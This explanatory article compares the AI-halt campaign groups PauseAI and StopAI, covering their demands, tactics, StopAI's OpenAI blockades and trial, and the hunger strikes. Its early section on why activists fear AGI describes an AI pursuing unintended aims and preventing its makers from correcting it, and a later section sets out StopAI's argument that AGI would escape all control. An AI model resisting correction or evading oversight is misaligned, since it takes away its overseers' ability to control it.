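# PauseAI and StopAI: does a radical group help or harm the moderate campaign to halt advanced AI?

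## What are PauseAI and StopAI, and what is a radical flank?

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and the public can keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Its members hold lawful demonstrations, write to politicians, brief them in person and train new volunteers to do the same.

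StopAI is a group from Oakland, California. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, started it in 2024. It wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its members practise civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and nonviolently for a political cause, usually accepting arrest. They are best known for blocking the doors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT.

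The two groups oppose the same companies for much the same reason, and journalists sometimes write about them together, as Goldman (2026) did for Fortune in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Sociologists have studied whether a more extreme group helps or harms a less extreme one in other movements, and they call this influence the radical flank effect.

### Why the activists fear AGI and superintelligence

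The activists worry about AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. PauseAI Global (2026), which coordinates the PauseAI network, says in its charter that it is not anti-technology.

The fear starts with how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern system on large amounts of data rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can yet inspect the result and reliably tell what aims it has learned. This is tolerable in a weak system, because people notice its mistakes and correct them. A system that outthinks its makers could pursue an aim they never intended, foresee their attempts to correct it and prevent them. Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics and now helps to lead PauseAI Germany, explains his worry through Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", according to Walsroder Zeitung's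 *PauseAI* (2026). The apprentice enchants a broom to carry water, forgets the word that stops it, and floods the house until his master comes home and stops the broom.

The worry is urgent because AI could advance quickly. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports that a man at a London march in November 2026 told reporters AI might reach human level and then superintelligence within a year or two. Companies are competing with each other, as are the United States and China, so nobody wants to stop alone. Campaigners therefore demand a halt that binds everyone at once.

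Some of the people who build these systems share the fear. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Millions of readers then learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher, though these odds are personal judgements rather than measurements. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and become safe, but who now saw a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Some sceptics suspect that such warnings are a marketing ploy by the companies.

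### How PauseAI grew

An open letter inspired PauseAI's central demand, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in the AI newsletter Transformer. The letter, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but the labs carried on. Two months later Meindertsma put his job as head of a software firm on hold and started PauseAI. The group appeals to governments rather than labs, asks for a treaty, and sets a condition for ending the pause instead of a minimum number of months.

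PauseAI's first public action, according to its *About Us* page, was a protest by a handful of people outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In February 2024 the organisers set up a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, with charitable tax status and an unpaid board. According to its *Legal Information* page, PauseAI is funded by donations, grants and merchandise sales.

PauseAI has always been short of money. In September 2025 it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the letter, and advertised four paid jobs. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal to donors, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes wrote that the network had run on less than $600,000 in total from 2023 to the middle of 2026. Da Rui is deputy director of the British chapter and Fournes is chief executive of PauseAI Global. They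 warned that the money would run out in October 2026, and estimated that the network needed $300,000 a year just to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned.

Part of the difficulty may be what donors are willing to be associated with. In a 2026 online discussion of PauseAI's affairs, one commenter wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor to AI safety work, had refused PauseAI because the fund had ruled out all advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence. The commenter added that the fund defined such calls broadly enough to include jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. This is one person's account of the fund's reasons, but if it is right, the fund judged PauseAI partly by the people it might seem to be associated with.

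In September 2025 PauseAI reported over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. By mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes counted more than 15 national groups and around 200 volunteer applications a month. About 300 people joined a march past AI company offices in London in February 2026, which the organisers called the largest AI safety protest until then. PauseAI shared that march with other groups, including Pull the Plug, which campaigns on the harms AI already causes.

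Tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days of Coxon's resignation, Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. The campaign's director recalled that only two people had attended the first British protest in 2023. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put attendance at the London march of 21 November 2026 at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency reported hundreds. Far fewer people marched than signed up, which is unsurprising because marching takes much more time.

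### Separate organisations under one name

"PauseAI" covers several bodies, and the differences matter when someone praises or blames "PauseAI" for something.

PauseAI Global coordinates the network. Fournes, a former machine learning engineer, directed the French chapter before he became chief executive. PauseAI announced his appointment in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Meindertsma now chairs the board. Since early 2026 the network has been a federation in which national chapters run their own campaigns but accept a common code of conduct and use the name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke.

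PauseAI UK belongs to this federation. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who was studying for a doctorate at Oxford, leads the group. It began as a division of PauseAI Global, which paid for its staff and expenses, roughly £100,000 a year. Under the federal model, it has to raise its own funds.

PauseAI US is an independent organisation founded and run by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. PauseAI used to list her among the heads of its national chapters, but by September 2026 the relationship had broken down and PauseAI had publicly withdrawn its endorsement. They disagreed over Elmore's habit of condemning individual people in the AI field by name. "We do not attack their character. We do not make humans the problem," PauseAI wrote in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Some readers of the announcement thought the break was overdue, while others found it absurd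 to treat criticism of a person's character as a breach of nonviolence. The dispute was about tone, since neither organisation breaks the law in its campaigns.

### Their neighbours

Most of the money spent on AI safety has gone to people who don't protest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, for about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants meant to make elite institutions take the risk of extinction seriously. The spending produced trained people who found work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the US government. This strategy, known as the inside game, seeks influence through jobs, expert advice and lobbying instead of public pressure.

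ControlAI stands between the insiders and the protesters. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup, in 2023. Its staff lobby politicians and advertise to the public, but they don't organise demonstrations. By late 2025, their most notable success was persuading British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the extinction risk from AI. Their advertising has included a blimp over the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Transformer notes that they sharply criticise the insiders' largest donor.

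By the end of 2026, many groups were campaigning against advanced AI. On 20 October a coalition held a national walkout in the United States under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page lists partners including a nurses' union, the consumer group Public Citizen and the climate campaigners of the Sunrise Movement. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covers the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters that day. On 2 December Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices (Pho, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026). Three days later the environmental group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people through London. StopAI is therefore only one of several groups that could make PauseAI look moderate or damage its reputation, which makes it harder to attribute any change in PauseAI's standing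 to StopAI.

### The radical flank effect

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose goals or tactics are more extreme than those of the rest, the moderate flank. Herbert Haines, an American sociologist, developed the idea of a radical flank effect in a 1984 article on the funding of civil rights organisations and in the 1988 book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*. He found that outside donations to moderate organisations grew during the years of rising Black militancy, and concluded that the radicals had, on balance, helped the moderates. This contradicted a common opinion at the time, that the militants had hurt the moderate organisations by provoking a white backlash. His conclusion is open to challenge because donors in the 1960s also had other reasons to give.

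Haines allowed for both positive and negative effects. A positive radical flank effect occurs when radicals cause moderates to gain support, access or favorable policy. This can happen because the moderates' demands look reasonable beside more extreme ones, or because the radicals create a crisis and the authorities turn to the moderates to settle it. A negative radical flank effect occurs when radicals cause moderates to lose any of these, typically because the public or the authorities hold the whole movement responsible for what its most extreme members do.

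The same radical act can either help or harm a moderate campaign. In an invented example, a company plans a chemical plant outside a town. A residents' association asks the council to delay the plant until independent engineers have checked it, and 40% of townspeople agree. Then members of a second group, which wants the plant never to open, chain themselves to the gates for a day and block traffic.

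Suppose most people in the town can tell the two groups apart. Some who had thought a delay excessive now see it as the sensible middle course, and support for the association rises to 50 in 100. Suppose instead that people have heard only that "the plant protesters" blocked the road. Some of the association's supporters do not want to be taken for people who block roads, and support falls to 30. The blockade is the same in both cases, but most townspeople can tell the groups apart only in the first. In a real town, both reactions would occur at once among different people, and a poll would show only the net change in support.

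The poll could also mislead if a similar plant elsewhere had leaked gas in the same week, because support for a delay might then have risen without any blockade. Similarly, when PauseAI UK had a sudden rush of recruits in September 2026, Miller attributed it to Coxon's warning, without mentioning StopAI.

Groups can be radical in their demands, their tactics, or both. Someone who glues a hand to a ministry door to demand yearly safety inspections has a modest goal and a radical tactic. PauseAI is nearly the reverse. It uses letters, petitions and marches to demand an international halt to advanced AI development, the central project of some of the world's richest companies. StopAI is radical in both its demands and its tactics, which makes its influence harder to judge. Its demand for a permanent ban might make a pause look like a compromise even without any arrests, while blocking a doorway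 might put people off before they learn what the protesters want. Tone may matter too. In the argument over PauseAI US, one commenter defended Elmore's harshness as a special case of the radical flank effect because it let others speak more bluntly. Another doubted that abrasive moral condemnation had done much for animal advocacy.

Whether a group is "moderate" or "radical" also depends on which groups it is compared with, and the AI case involves two comparisons. In the first, StopAI is the radical flank and PauseAI is the moderate group, and StopAI could increase or reduce PauseAI's membership, donations, press coverage and access to politicians. In the second, both groups together form the radical flank, and the moderates are the people who seek ordinary AI regulation, such as safety reporting by developers or liability for the harm their systems do. Some companies accept such rules.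 Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2025.

PauseAI belongs to both camps here, because its members also campaign for ordinary regulation. In 2025 its American volunteers joined others in pressing senators to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a federal bill, and PauseAI UK has called for an AI liability law. The two comparisons can also give different results. PauseAI might lose supporters because people associate it with StopAI, while the presence of both groups might make a reporting requirement look mild to a legislator.

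## Why did StopAI split from PauseAI, and how do their demands and rules differ?

StopAI's founders split from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law and PauseAI would not let them. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI, and Reichstadter came to San Francisco in 2024. Morgan (2026) writes in *Inside the AI resistance* that the two bonded over the idea of civil resistance.

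Reichstadter had already gone on hunger strike in April 2022, when he spent two weeks outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change. Two months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest the Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion.

StopAI grew out of an informal hashtag, "No AGI", according to Transformer. Most accounts name only Kirchner and Reichstadter as founders, but a StopAI press release (2025) also lists Derek Allen.

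Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman of StopAI's founders, "I kicked them out." She said the pair had pushed for illegal civil disobedience. PauseAI gave a milder version, quoted in Transformer, in which its leaders "did not allow" the two men to take illegal direct action. Morgan's article, which draws on an interview with Reichstadter, comes closest to the founders' own account and does not mention an expulsion. All three versions agree on the cause and differ only on whether Elmore expelled the founders or they left.

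Reichstadter's later exit from StopAI is similarly unclear. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while StopAI said in April 2026 that it had removed both founders in 2025.

### Have the groups worked together?

In November 2025, PauseAI US said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". Transformer, which quotes this statement, also reports that PauseAI organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024.

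Both can be true. Transformer gives only the year of the protest, and the usual accounts date StopAI's founding only to 2024. The protest may have been the one in February 2024, when PauseAI members gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, partly because the company had changed its policy against military use of its models. If StopAI did not exist yet, PauseAI was working with one of its own activists, who later founded a rival. If it did, PauseAI US's statement is wrong, or true only in the narrow sense that Kirchner took part as an individual. The evidence does not refute the statement, but the two groups clearly have a shared past.

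The two groups have since attracted different kinds of people. PauseAI's best-known leaders came from software, AI research and animal welfare. StopAI found some of its members at other protests. Wynd Kaufmyn, who sits on its leadership council, met the founders at a pro-Palestine demonstration. She told Morgan that for her the campaign is about "being anti-establishment, being anti-fascist". Members of Extinction Rebellion mentor the group.

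### What each group wants governments to stop

Both groups draw their first line at GPT-4. PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to training anything more powerful. In its proposal of February 2025, PauseAI (2025) spoke of "the most powerful general AI systems" instead, but the line hardly moved. The halt would cover any general model that meets one of three tests:

- It has more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
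- Its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
- Its expected score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, is above 86%.

StopAI's proposal, an undated document last edited in late 2024 or after, also uses GPT-4 and 10^25 operations as thresholds, but it demands much more. PauseAI would stop new training, and says in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI would stay legal. StopAI wants governments to destroy every model at or above GPT-4's level and disband the companies or divisions that make them. Companies have repeatedly surpassed GPT-4 since 2023, so by late 2026 this would mean deleting the AI systems that most people use.

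StopAI then proposes to lower the limit to 10^12 operations, which is ten trillion times stricter, in case better methods let developers build dangerous systems with less computing. It says this would leave room for some specialised tools, and compares the limit with the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The comparison is mistaken because Watson's figure is a speed, in operations per second, while a training limit counts total operations. An ordinary laptop can perform a trillion operations in seconds. Training a small program to read handwritten digits, a common classroom exercise, can take a few hundred billion. The limit would therefore outlaw nearly every neural network in use, including the image recognition that helps doctors diagnose cancer, which PauseAI expressly exempts. StopAI would phase these systems out to protect infrastructure, but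 adds that even a collapse of infrastructure would be better than extinction.

Some of StopAI's demands have little to do with superintelligence. It wants a complete ban on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and wants each profession to be able to vote to ban AI tools from its work. PauseAI's extra measures are narrower. It would ban training on copyrighted material and make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. PauseAI US asks for a treaty and for federal and state safeguards on frontier AI, the most capable general systems at a given time.

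StopAI sometimes campaigns on only some of its demands. On its social media profile in January 2026, it called only for a permanent global ban on superintelligence, but a month later Morgan described its goal as a ban on both AGI and superintelligence.

### Who would enforce the halt?

PauseAI wants a treaty and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before they trained or released a large model. Inspectors would look for secret training by tracking AI chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks individual countries, above all the United States, could act at once, but it does not expect any country or company to hold back for long while its rivals continue. It therefore wants a faster treaty process that includes the United States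 and China and that no single country can veto.

StopAI would begin with the United States, where it wants a new federal agency and wants the government to track computer hardware as it tracks supplies for nuclear weapons. It hopes to win this by drawing 3.5% of the population, about 12 million people, into peaceful protest. It takes that threshold from research on movements that overthrew governments. If the governments of China and Russia then refused to stop, StopAI would help people there resist them. Most critics of a halt worry that a rival country might carry on, and StopAI's plan for that problem is much less developed than PauseAI's.

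### How different is a pause from a permanent ban?

PauseAI's two conditions for ending the pause are safety and democratic control. In a later version of the proposal, PauseAI (2026) adds that a large enough coalition of countries could veto the release of even a safe superhuman system, for example because they objected to the values its makers had given it.

PauseAI also accepts that developers may never meet the safety condition, because the alignment problem (making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend) may be unsolvable. In that case, PauseAI writes, "we should never allow training of such systems". StopAI believes the problem is unsolvable. It argues that no experiment could ever show that an AGI would stay safe forever, so nobody should build one.

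PauseAI wants to halt the development of advanced AI until developers can show that it is safe. StopAI wants a permanent ban because it believes no developer could ever show that. If StopAI is right, both demands would prevent advanced AI from ever being built. The outcomes would differ only if a developer produced a convincing case that its system was safe.

How long PauseAI's pause would last therefore depends on what evidence of safety it would accept, and its wording varies. In its proposal, PauseAI requires that safety "can be guaranteed", while in its FAQ it asks for "provably safe AI". Regulators let airliners fly because the measured risk is very low, even though nobody has proved that they will never crash. If PauseAI wants that kind of assurance, its pause could end, but if it wants a proof that holds for all time, as StopAI does, its pause would probably last as long as StopAI's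 ban.

The two policies would still differ in what happened during the halt. In *Mitigating pause failures*, PauseAI proposes a way to approve certain training runs, because researchers may need to work with AI systems to learn how to make them safe. Its agency would also meet regularly to discuss progress in safety research, so its officials would have to consider a way to control AGI if a researcher found one. StopAI would give posts in its agency only to people who believe that controlling AGI is impossible, so its officials would have ruled out any solution before they took the job.

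### The claim of a 99% risk

In October 2024 StopAI announced a sit-in at OpenAI in a press release that put the probability of AGI causing human extinction above 99%. The group argued that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI won't eventually want something that leads to our extinction. But a lack of proof that something won't happen doesn't by itself make it 99% likely. Nobody can prove that a particular bridge will never fall down, for example. A StopAI organiser who shared the release online conceded that the argument skipped some steps, and tried to supply them.

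The organiser's version concerns the very long run. It begins with the limits of proof, since researchers cannot test an AGI before one exists or model all the ways a self-modifying machine would affect the world around it. Complex machines also sometimes fail. An AGI that did most human work and managed much of the environment would have many opportunities to fail badly, and the risk would build up over time.

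Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. The chance that humanity survives for *n* years is then 0.99^*n*, which drops below 1% after about 460 years. A smaller constant risk gives the same result over a longer period. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year because the system's operators learn from mistakes, the total risk stays below 2% forever. The 99% figure is therefore right only if the yearly risk does not shrink too quickly.

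The organiser argues that it cannot, for a reason that resembles natural selection. An AGI would consist of many pieces of hardware and code, all slightly different and constantly copied and replaced. Pieces that happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them survive and multiply would become more common. Machines do well in conditions that kill people, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, so over time the machines would push the world towards those conditions. This would happen whatever goals the designers had given the AGI, because no control system could catch every such change.

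The argument is weak in its claim about control, because engineers already keep power grids and aircraft working by finding faults before they add up, and a more intelligent system might do this better than people can. Defenders answer that people notice environmental damage partly because it hurts them, whereas an AGI would not depend on the living world and could let it decay without harm to itself. This is a reason to worry about an AGI that does not care about people, but it is less persuasive for one that does, since that AGI would have its own reason to watch for the damage. The argument describes a way things could go wrong, but it does not establish how likely that is, let alone a probability above 99%.

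Few experts come near that figure. In PauseAI's FAQ, AI safety researchers' estimates range from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14% and the median 5%. PauseAI warns that both groups may be biased, since people who fear AI are more likely to go into safety research and people who are optimistic about it are more likely to build it. StopAI's release cited expert estimates of 14% to 30%, well below its own number.

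Readers sympathetic to the cause told StopAI that this would hurt the group. One predicted that people would see the 99% figure, check what experts think, find that only a fringe agreed, and dismiss the group as cranks. Another doubted that many people check, and pointed out that Extinction Rebellion had become prominent with claims that went beyond the science. The organiser broadly accepted the criticism of the release.

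StopAI does not need the 99% figure to argue for a halt. PauseAI makes that argument by asking readers whether they would board a plane if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing. StopAI's own proposal does not use the 99% figure either, and relies on the claim that safety is impossible to prove. The group has also softened its tone. In July 2025 its slogan was "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" After Matthew Hall became leader that autumn, it began to talk more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the members still wanted to be honest about the danger, but did not want the message to be "all doom".

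### Rules on lawbreaking and violence

PauseAI's code of conduct requires protesters to obey all local, regional and national laws, follow police instructions unless these conflict with their rights or safety, and report anyone who breaks the code. PauseAI also asks volunteers to sign an agreement before they start. Elmore told Goldman that her organisation vets volunteers and keeps tight control of its message so that nobody associates it with extreme views.

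StopAI treats arrest as part of the plan, reasoning in its proposal that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone is dead. Before the October 2024 sit-in, it announced that its members would block OpenAI's gate, go back after each arrest, and continue until a court kept them in custody. They would then plead the necessity defence, the legal argument that a crime was justified because it prevented a greater harm.

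StopAI rules out violence, and counts damage to property as violence. Members may chain an office door shut, as they have done, but may not smash it. The group also promises to condemn anyone who turns violent, and it expelled Kirchner in November 2025 after he allegedly hit Hall.

PauseAI's idea of nonviolence also covers speech, and its protesters promise to avoid verbal aggression and offensive language. StopAI was looser about this in its first year or so. In February 2025, one of its protesters climbed onto a conference stage and called a speaker with ties to Anthropic a murderer. By April 2026, StopAI's new leaders described themselves as committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements", which is closer to PauseAI's rule.

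The groups also explain their rejection of violence differently. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI calls violent acts "morally wrong" as well as contrary to its aims. StopAI's proposal makes the practical argument that violence will not work and that peaceful movements have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. A practical argument offers less protection against violence, because a member who loses faith in peaceful protest also loses the stated reason for staying peaceful. StopAI has since added a moral argument. At a vigil outside San Francisco City Hall in late 2025, a speaker called the lives of AI company employees "sacred".

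| | Goals | Tactics |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Stop training models beyond about GPT-4's level until they are safe and under democratic control. Never resume if safety is impossible. Keep almost all existing AI. | Lobbying and lawful protest. No lawbreaking, violence or verbal aggression. |
| StopAI | Never build AGI or superintelligence. Destroy existing models at or above GPT-4's level. | Lawful protest and civil disobedience, including blockades. No violence against people or property. |

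Judged by their full proposals, PauseAI and StopAI differ more in goals than in tactics. An office worker who uses a chatbot every day would probably keep it under PauseAI's plan and would certainly lose it under StopAI's, which matters more to most people than whether a protester spends a night in jail. But few people will read StopAI's proposal. Most will know its short demand, a permanent ban on superintelligence, which sounds much like a pause that might never end. Judged by that demand, the groups differ more in tactics, since StopAI blocks doors and PauseAI forbids its members to break any law.

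## What has StopAI done, and what came of it?

StopAI planned to block the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, wait for the police, and use the resulting court case to argue publicly that AI is dangerous. Its members began in the autumn of 2024. By August 2026 one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, had blocked the doors, been arrested, gone to court, and been jailed.

### How the blockades were supposed to work

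In October 2024 StopAI claimed that a small group could easily stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centres. The organiser who shared its press release online thought a few people blocking a doorway could annoy OpenAI and attract attention, but that stopping AI would take many larger communities acting together to restrict its data, labour, uses and hardware.

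The organiser thought the public was already sympathetic. In a 2023 poll, 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. But answering a poll takes little effort, and the organiser doubted that most of these people felt strongly about it. StopAI hoped its blockades would show them that they could act.

The trial mattered as much as the blockade, because a defendant who pleads necessity admits the act, and a trial for trespass could then become an argument about whether AI threatens everyone's life. StopAI's members planned to testify about the harm AI already does as well as the risk of extinction. The organiser hoped an acquittal would let them block AI offices for as long as they liked. That was optimistic, because an acquittal does not bind the next jury, and climate activists had tried the same defence with mixed results. But even a conviction could help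 StopAI if jurors and reporters heard the evidence first.

The plan depended on the judge, since courts do not let every defendant argue necessity. They generally ask whether the danger was immediate and whether the defendant had a lawful way to prevent it. Both questions are difficult for StopAI, because nobody can say when AI might cause extinction, and PauseAI's members pursue a similar aim every week without breaking the law.

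### The blockades of 2024 and 2025

StopAI announced a sit-in for noon on Monday 21 October 2024 at the gate of OpenAI's office on Florida Street. Reichstadter later told KQED that the group had blocked OpenAI's doors "from October to February". Some members already faced charges from the 2024 protests when they returned for the blockade that led to Kaufmyn's conviction.

StopAI protested at OpenAI's new headquarters on Third Street on 22 February 2025. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was going to lock the doors. Reichstadter said that people had a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat to their lives, then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door. He, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of it.

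According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026), OpenAI then called 911 and asked to have the protesters removed. Police told them that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. Transformer counted three arrests, including Reichstadter's.

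The blockade can hardly have interrupted OpenAI's work, because 22 February was a Saturday and the offices were closed. Some later reports suggest otherwise. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, wrote that three members had chained themselves to the doors the previous year to stop employees going to work. This may refer to one of the 2024 protests, or it may loosely describe the February blockade, in which the protesters chained the doors but not themselves.

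StopAI also held lawful protests, about once a month according to Levy. One was scheduled outside the same building for two hours on a Friday afternoon in July 2025.

### The subpoena served on Sam Altman

In November 2025 an investigator working for StopAI's defence climbed on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to testify at the blockaders' trial. StopAI claimed responsibility online. It said the trial would be the first in which a jury of ordinary people considered whether AI threatens humanity.

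The subpoena made national headlines. Reichstadter credited the blockades, and he was partly right, since without them there would have been no charges and no trial at which Altman could testify. But the publicity came from surprising a celebrity with a subpoena in front of an audience, which is legal. Police had arrested several people at the blockades, but none of those arrests gave StopAI as memorable an image.

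Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge. The court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn told reporters before her trial that her lawyers hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defence.

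### Three defendants, one trial

Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner faced charges. None of them denied blocking the doors, and they said they were going to court to publicise their cause. Only Kaufmyn had stood trial by June 2026.

Kirchner did not appear at the hearing on 21 November 2025, and Judge Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day over a threat that the authorities attributed to him. When Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, nobody in StopAI had seen Kirchner since he disappeared.

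Reichstadter returned to OpenAI's headquarters on 4 December 2025 for a protest he had announced online the day before, although a judge had ordered him to stay away. Police arrested him, and he was still in the county jail without bond the next day. StopAI had planned in 2024 to return after arrests and end up in custody, but Reichstadter had left the group before this protest and acted without it. Morgan found him still awaiting trial in February 2026.

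The court postponed the trial from 21 November to 5 December, then to 29 January, and the jury convicted Kaufmyn in June, more than 15 months after the blockade. In November she had said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. On that timeline, a strategy that takes more than a year to reach a jury is very slow.

Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence, and less if not. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, testified before the jury as an expert witness. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report on the case, jurors were not convinced that the danger justified breaking the law. At least part of the necessity argument therefore seems to have reached the jury, though these accounts do not establish that the judge formally allowed the defence.

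The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. The jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours:

- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse at a riot

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the first conviction because of First Amendment issues, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. That would explain why Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) lists only the other three. The dismissal was a small legal success for StopAI, but it was based on protection for speech and not on anything the jury had heard about AI.

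The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day served earned another day's credit. She had faced up to a year and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. She could work off her fines and fees through 128 hours of community service. The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order, but Gazetteer SF mentions no appeal against the conviction.

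District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety to achieve their aims. Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony, and made her "disappointed in humans". Both may have read too much into the verdict. A juror could believe everything Russell said about AI and still convict, because chaining the door of a closed office does not obviously make anyone safer. The police had also offered the protesters a lawful place to stand a few feet away.

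### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Reichstadter's best-known protest was a hunger strike. On 1 September 2025 he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and for 30 days he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He gave a security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, for a meeting, and said he would continue until Amodei agreed.

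The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025) lists his three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to seek an international halt to the race, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike a few days later outside the London headquarters of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Denys Sheremet joined him there. Trazzi stopped about a week in, after he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to eat. Sheremet planned to carry on.

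Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter did. He wanted DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same. The San Francisco Standard attributes this condition to Reichstadter too, but his statement called on Anthropic to stop immediately. The condition matters because AI companies often defend their work by saying that a rival would carry on without them. Unlike Reichstadter's demand, Trazzi's would not require a company to stop until its rivals agreed to stop too.

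Morgan reports that Anthropic and DeepMind did not respond to the hunger strikes, although Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered them. Futurism published Wilkins's *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic’s Headquarters* within days. Reichstadter ended his strike on the thirtieth day without having met Amodei. He later said he stopped because his body was beginning to shut down.

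The hunger strikes drew attention without breaking the law, though at some risk to the strikers' health. They also gave an outlet to people who found ordinary protest too mild. Trazzi told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him. He thought pressure on a company came from "coming every day" and "actually being annoying". He followed the example of Gandhi's fasts, and also credited Reichstadter.

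### Was Reichstadter acting for StopAI?

News reports often attribute the hunger strike outside Anthropic to StopAI. Levy lists it among the group's actions, and Gazetteer SF describes the striker, Reichstadter, as a member. But he had probably left before the strike began on 1 September, which would make it his own action rather than the group's. A Stop AI press release of 24 July 2025 still names him as a co-founder and press contact, and Morgan dates his departure to August. His arrest in December also came after he left. The London strikes were likewise Trazzi's and Sheremet's own actions.

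In April 2026, shortly after an attack on Altman's home, StopAI said it had removed Reichstadter, according to Goldman. Yet he spoke at StopAI's press conference on the morning Kaufmyn's trial began, and Gazetteer SF called him arguably the most radical and best-known activist "currently affiliated" with the group.

These accounts are compatible if "affiliated" does not mean "a member". Reichstadter was Kaufmyn's co-defendant, and StopAI was willing to share a platform with him. He may have quietly rejoined after April, but nothing indicates that he had regained a formal role, so he is best described as a former member and a continuing ally. StopAI distanced itself from him when the press was asking about violence but welcomed him when it wanted attention for a trial, so it is understandable that reporters treat his protests as the group's.

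### From one reporter to international coverage

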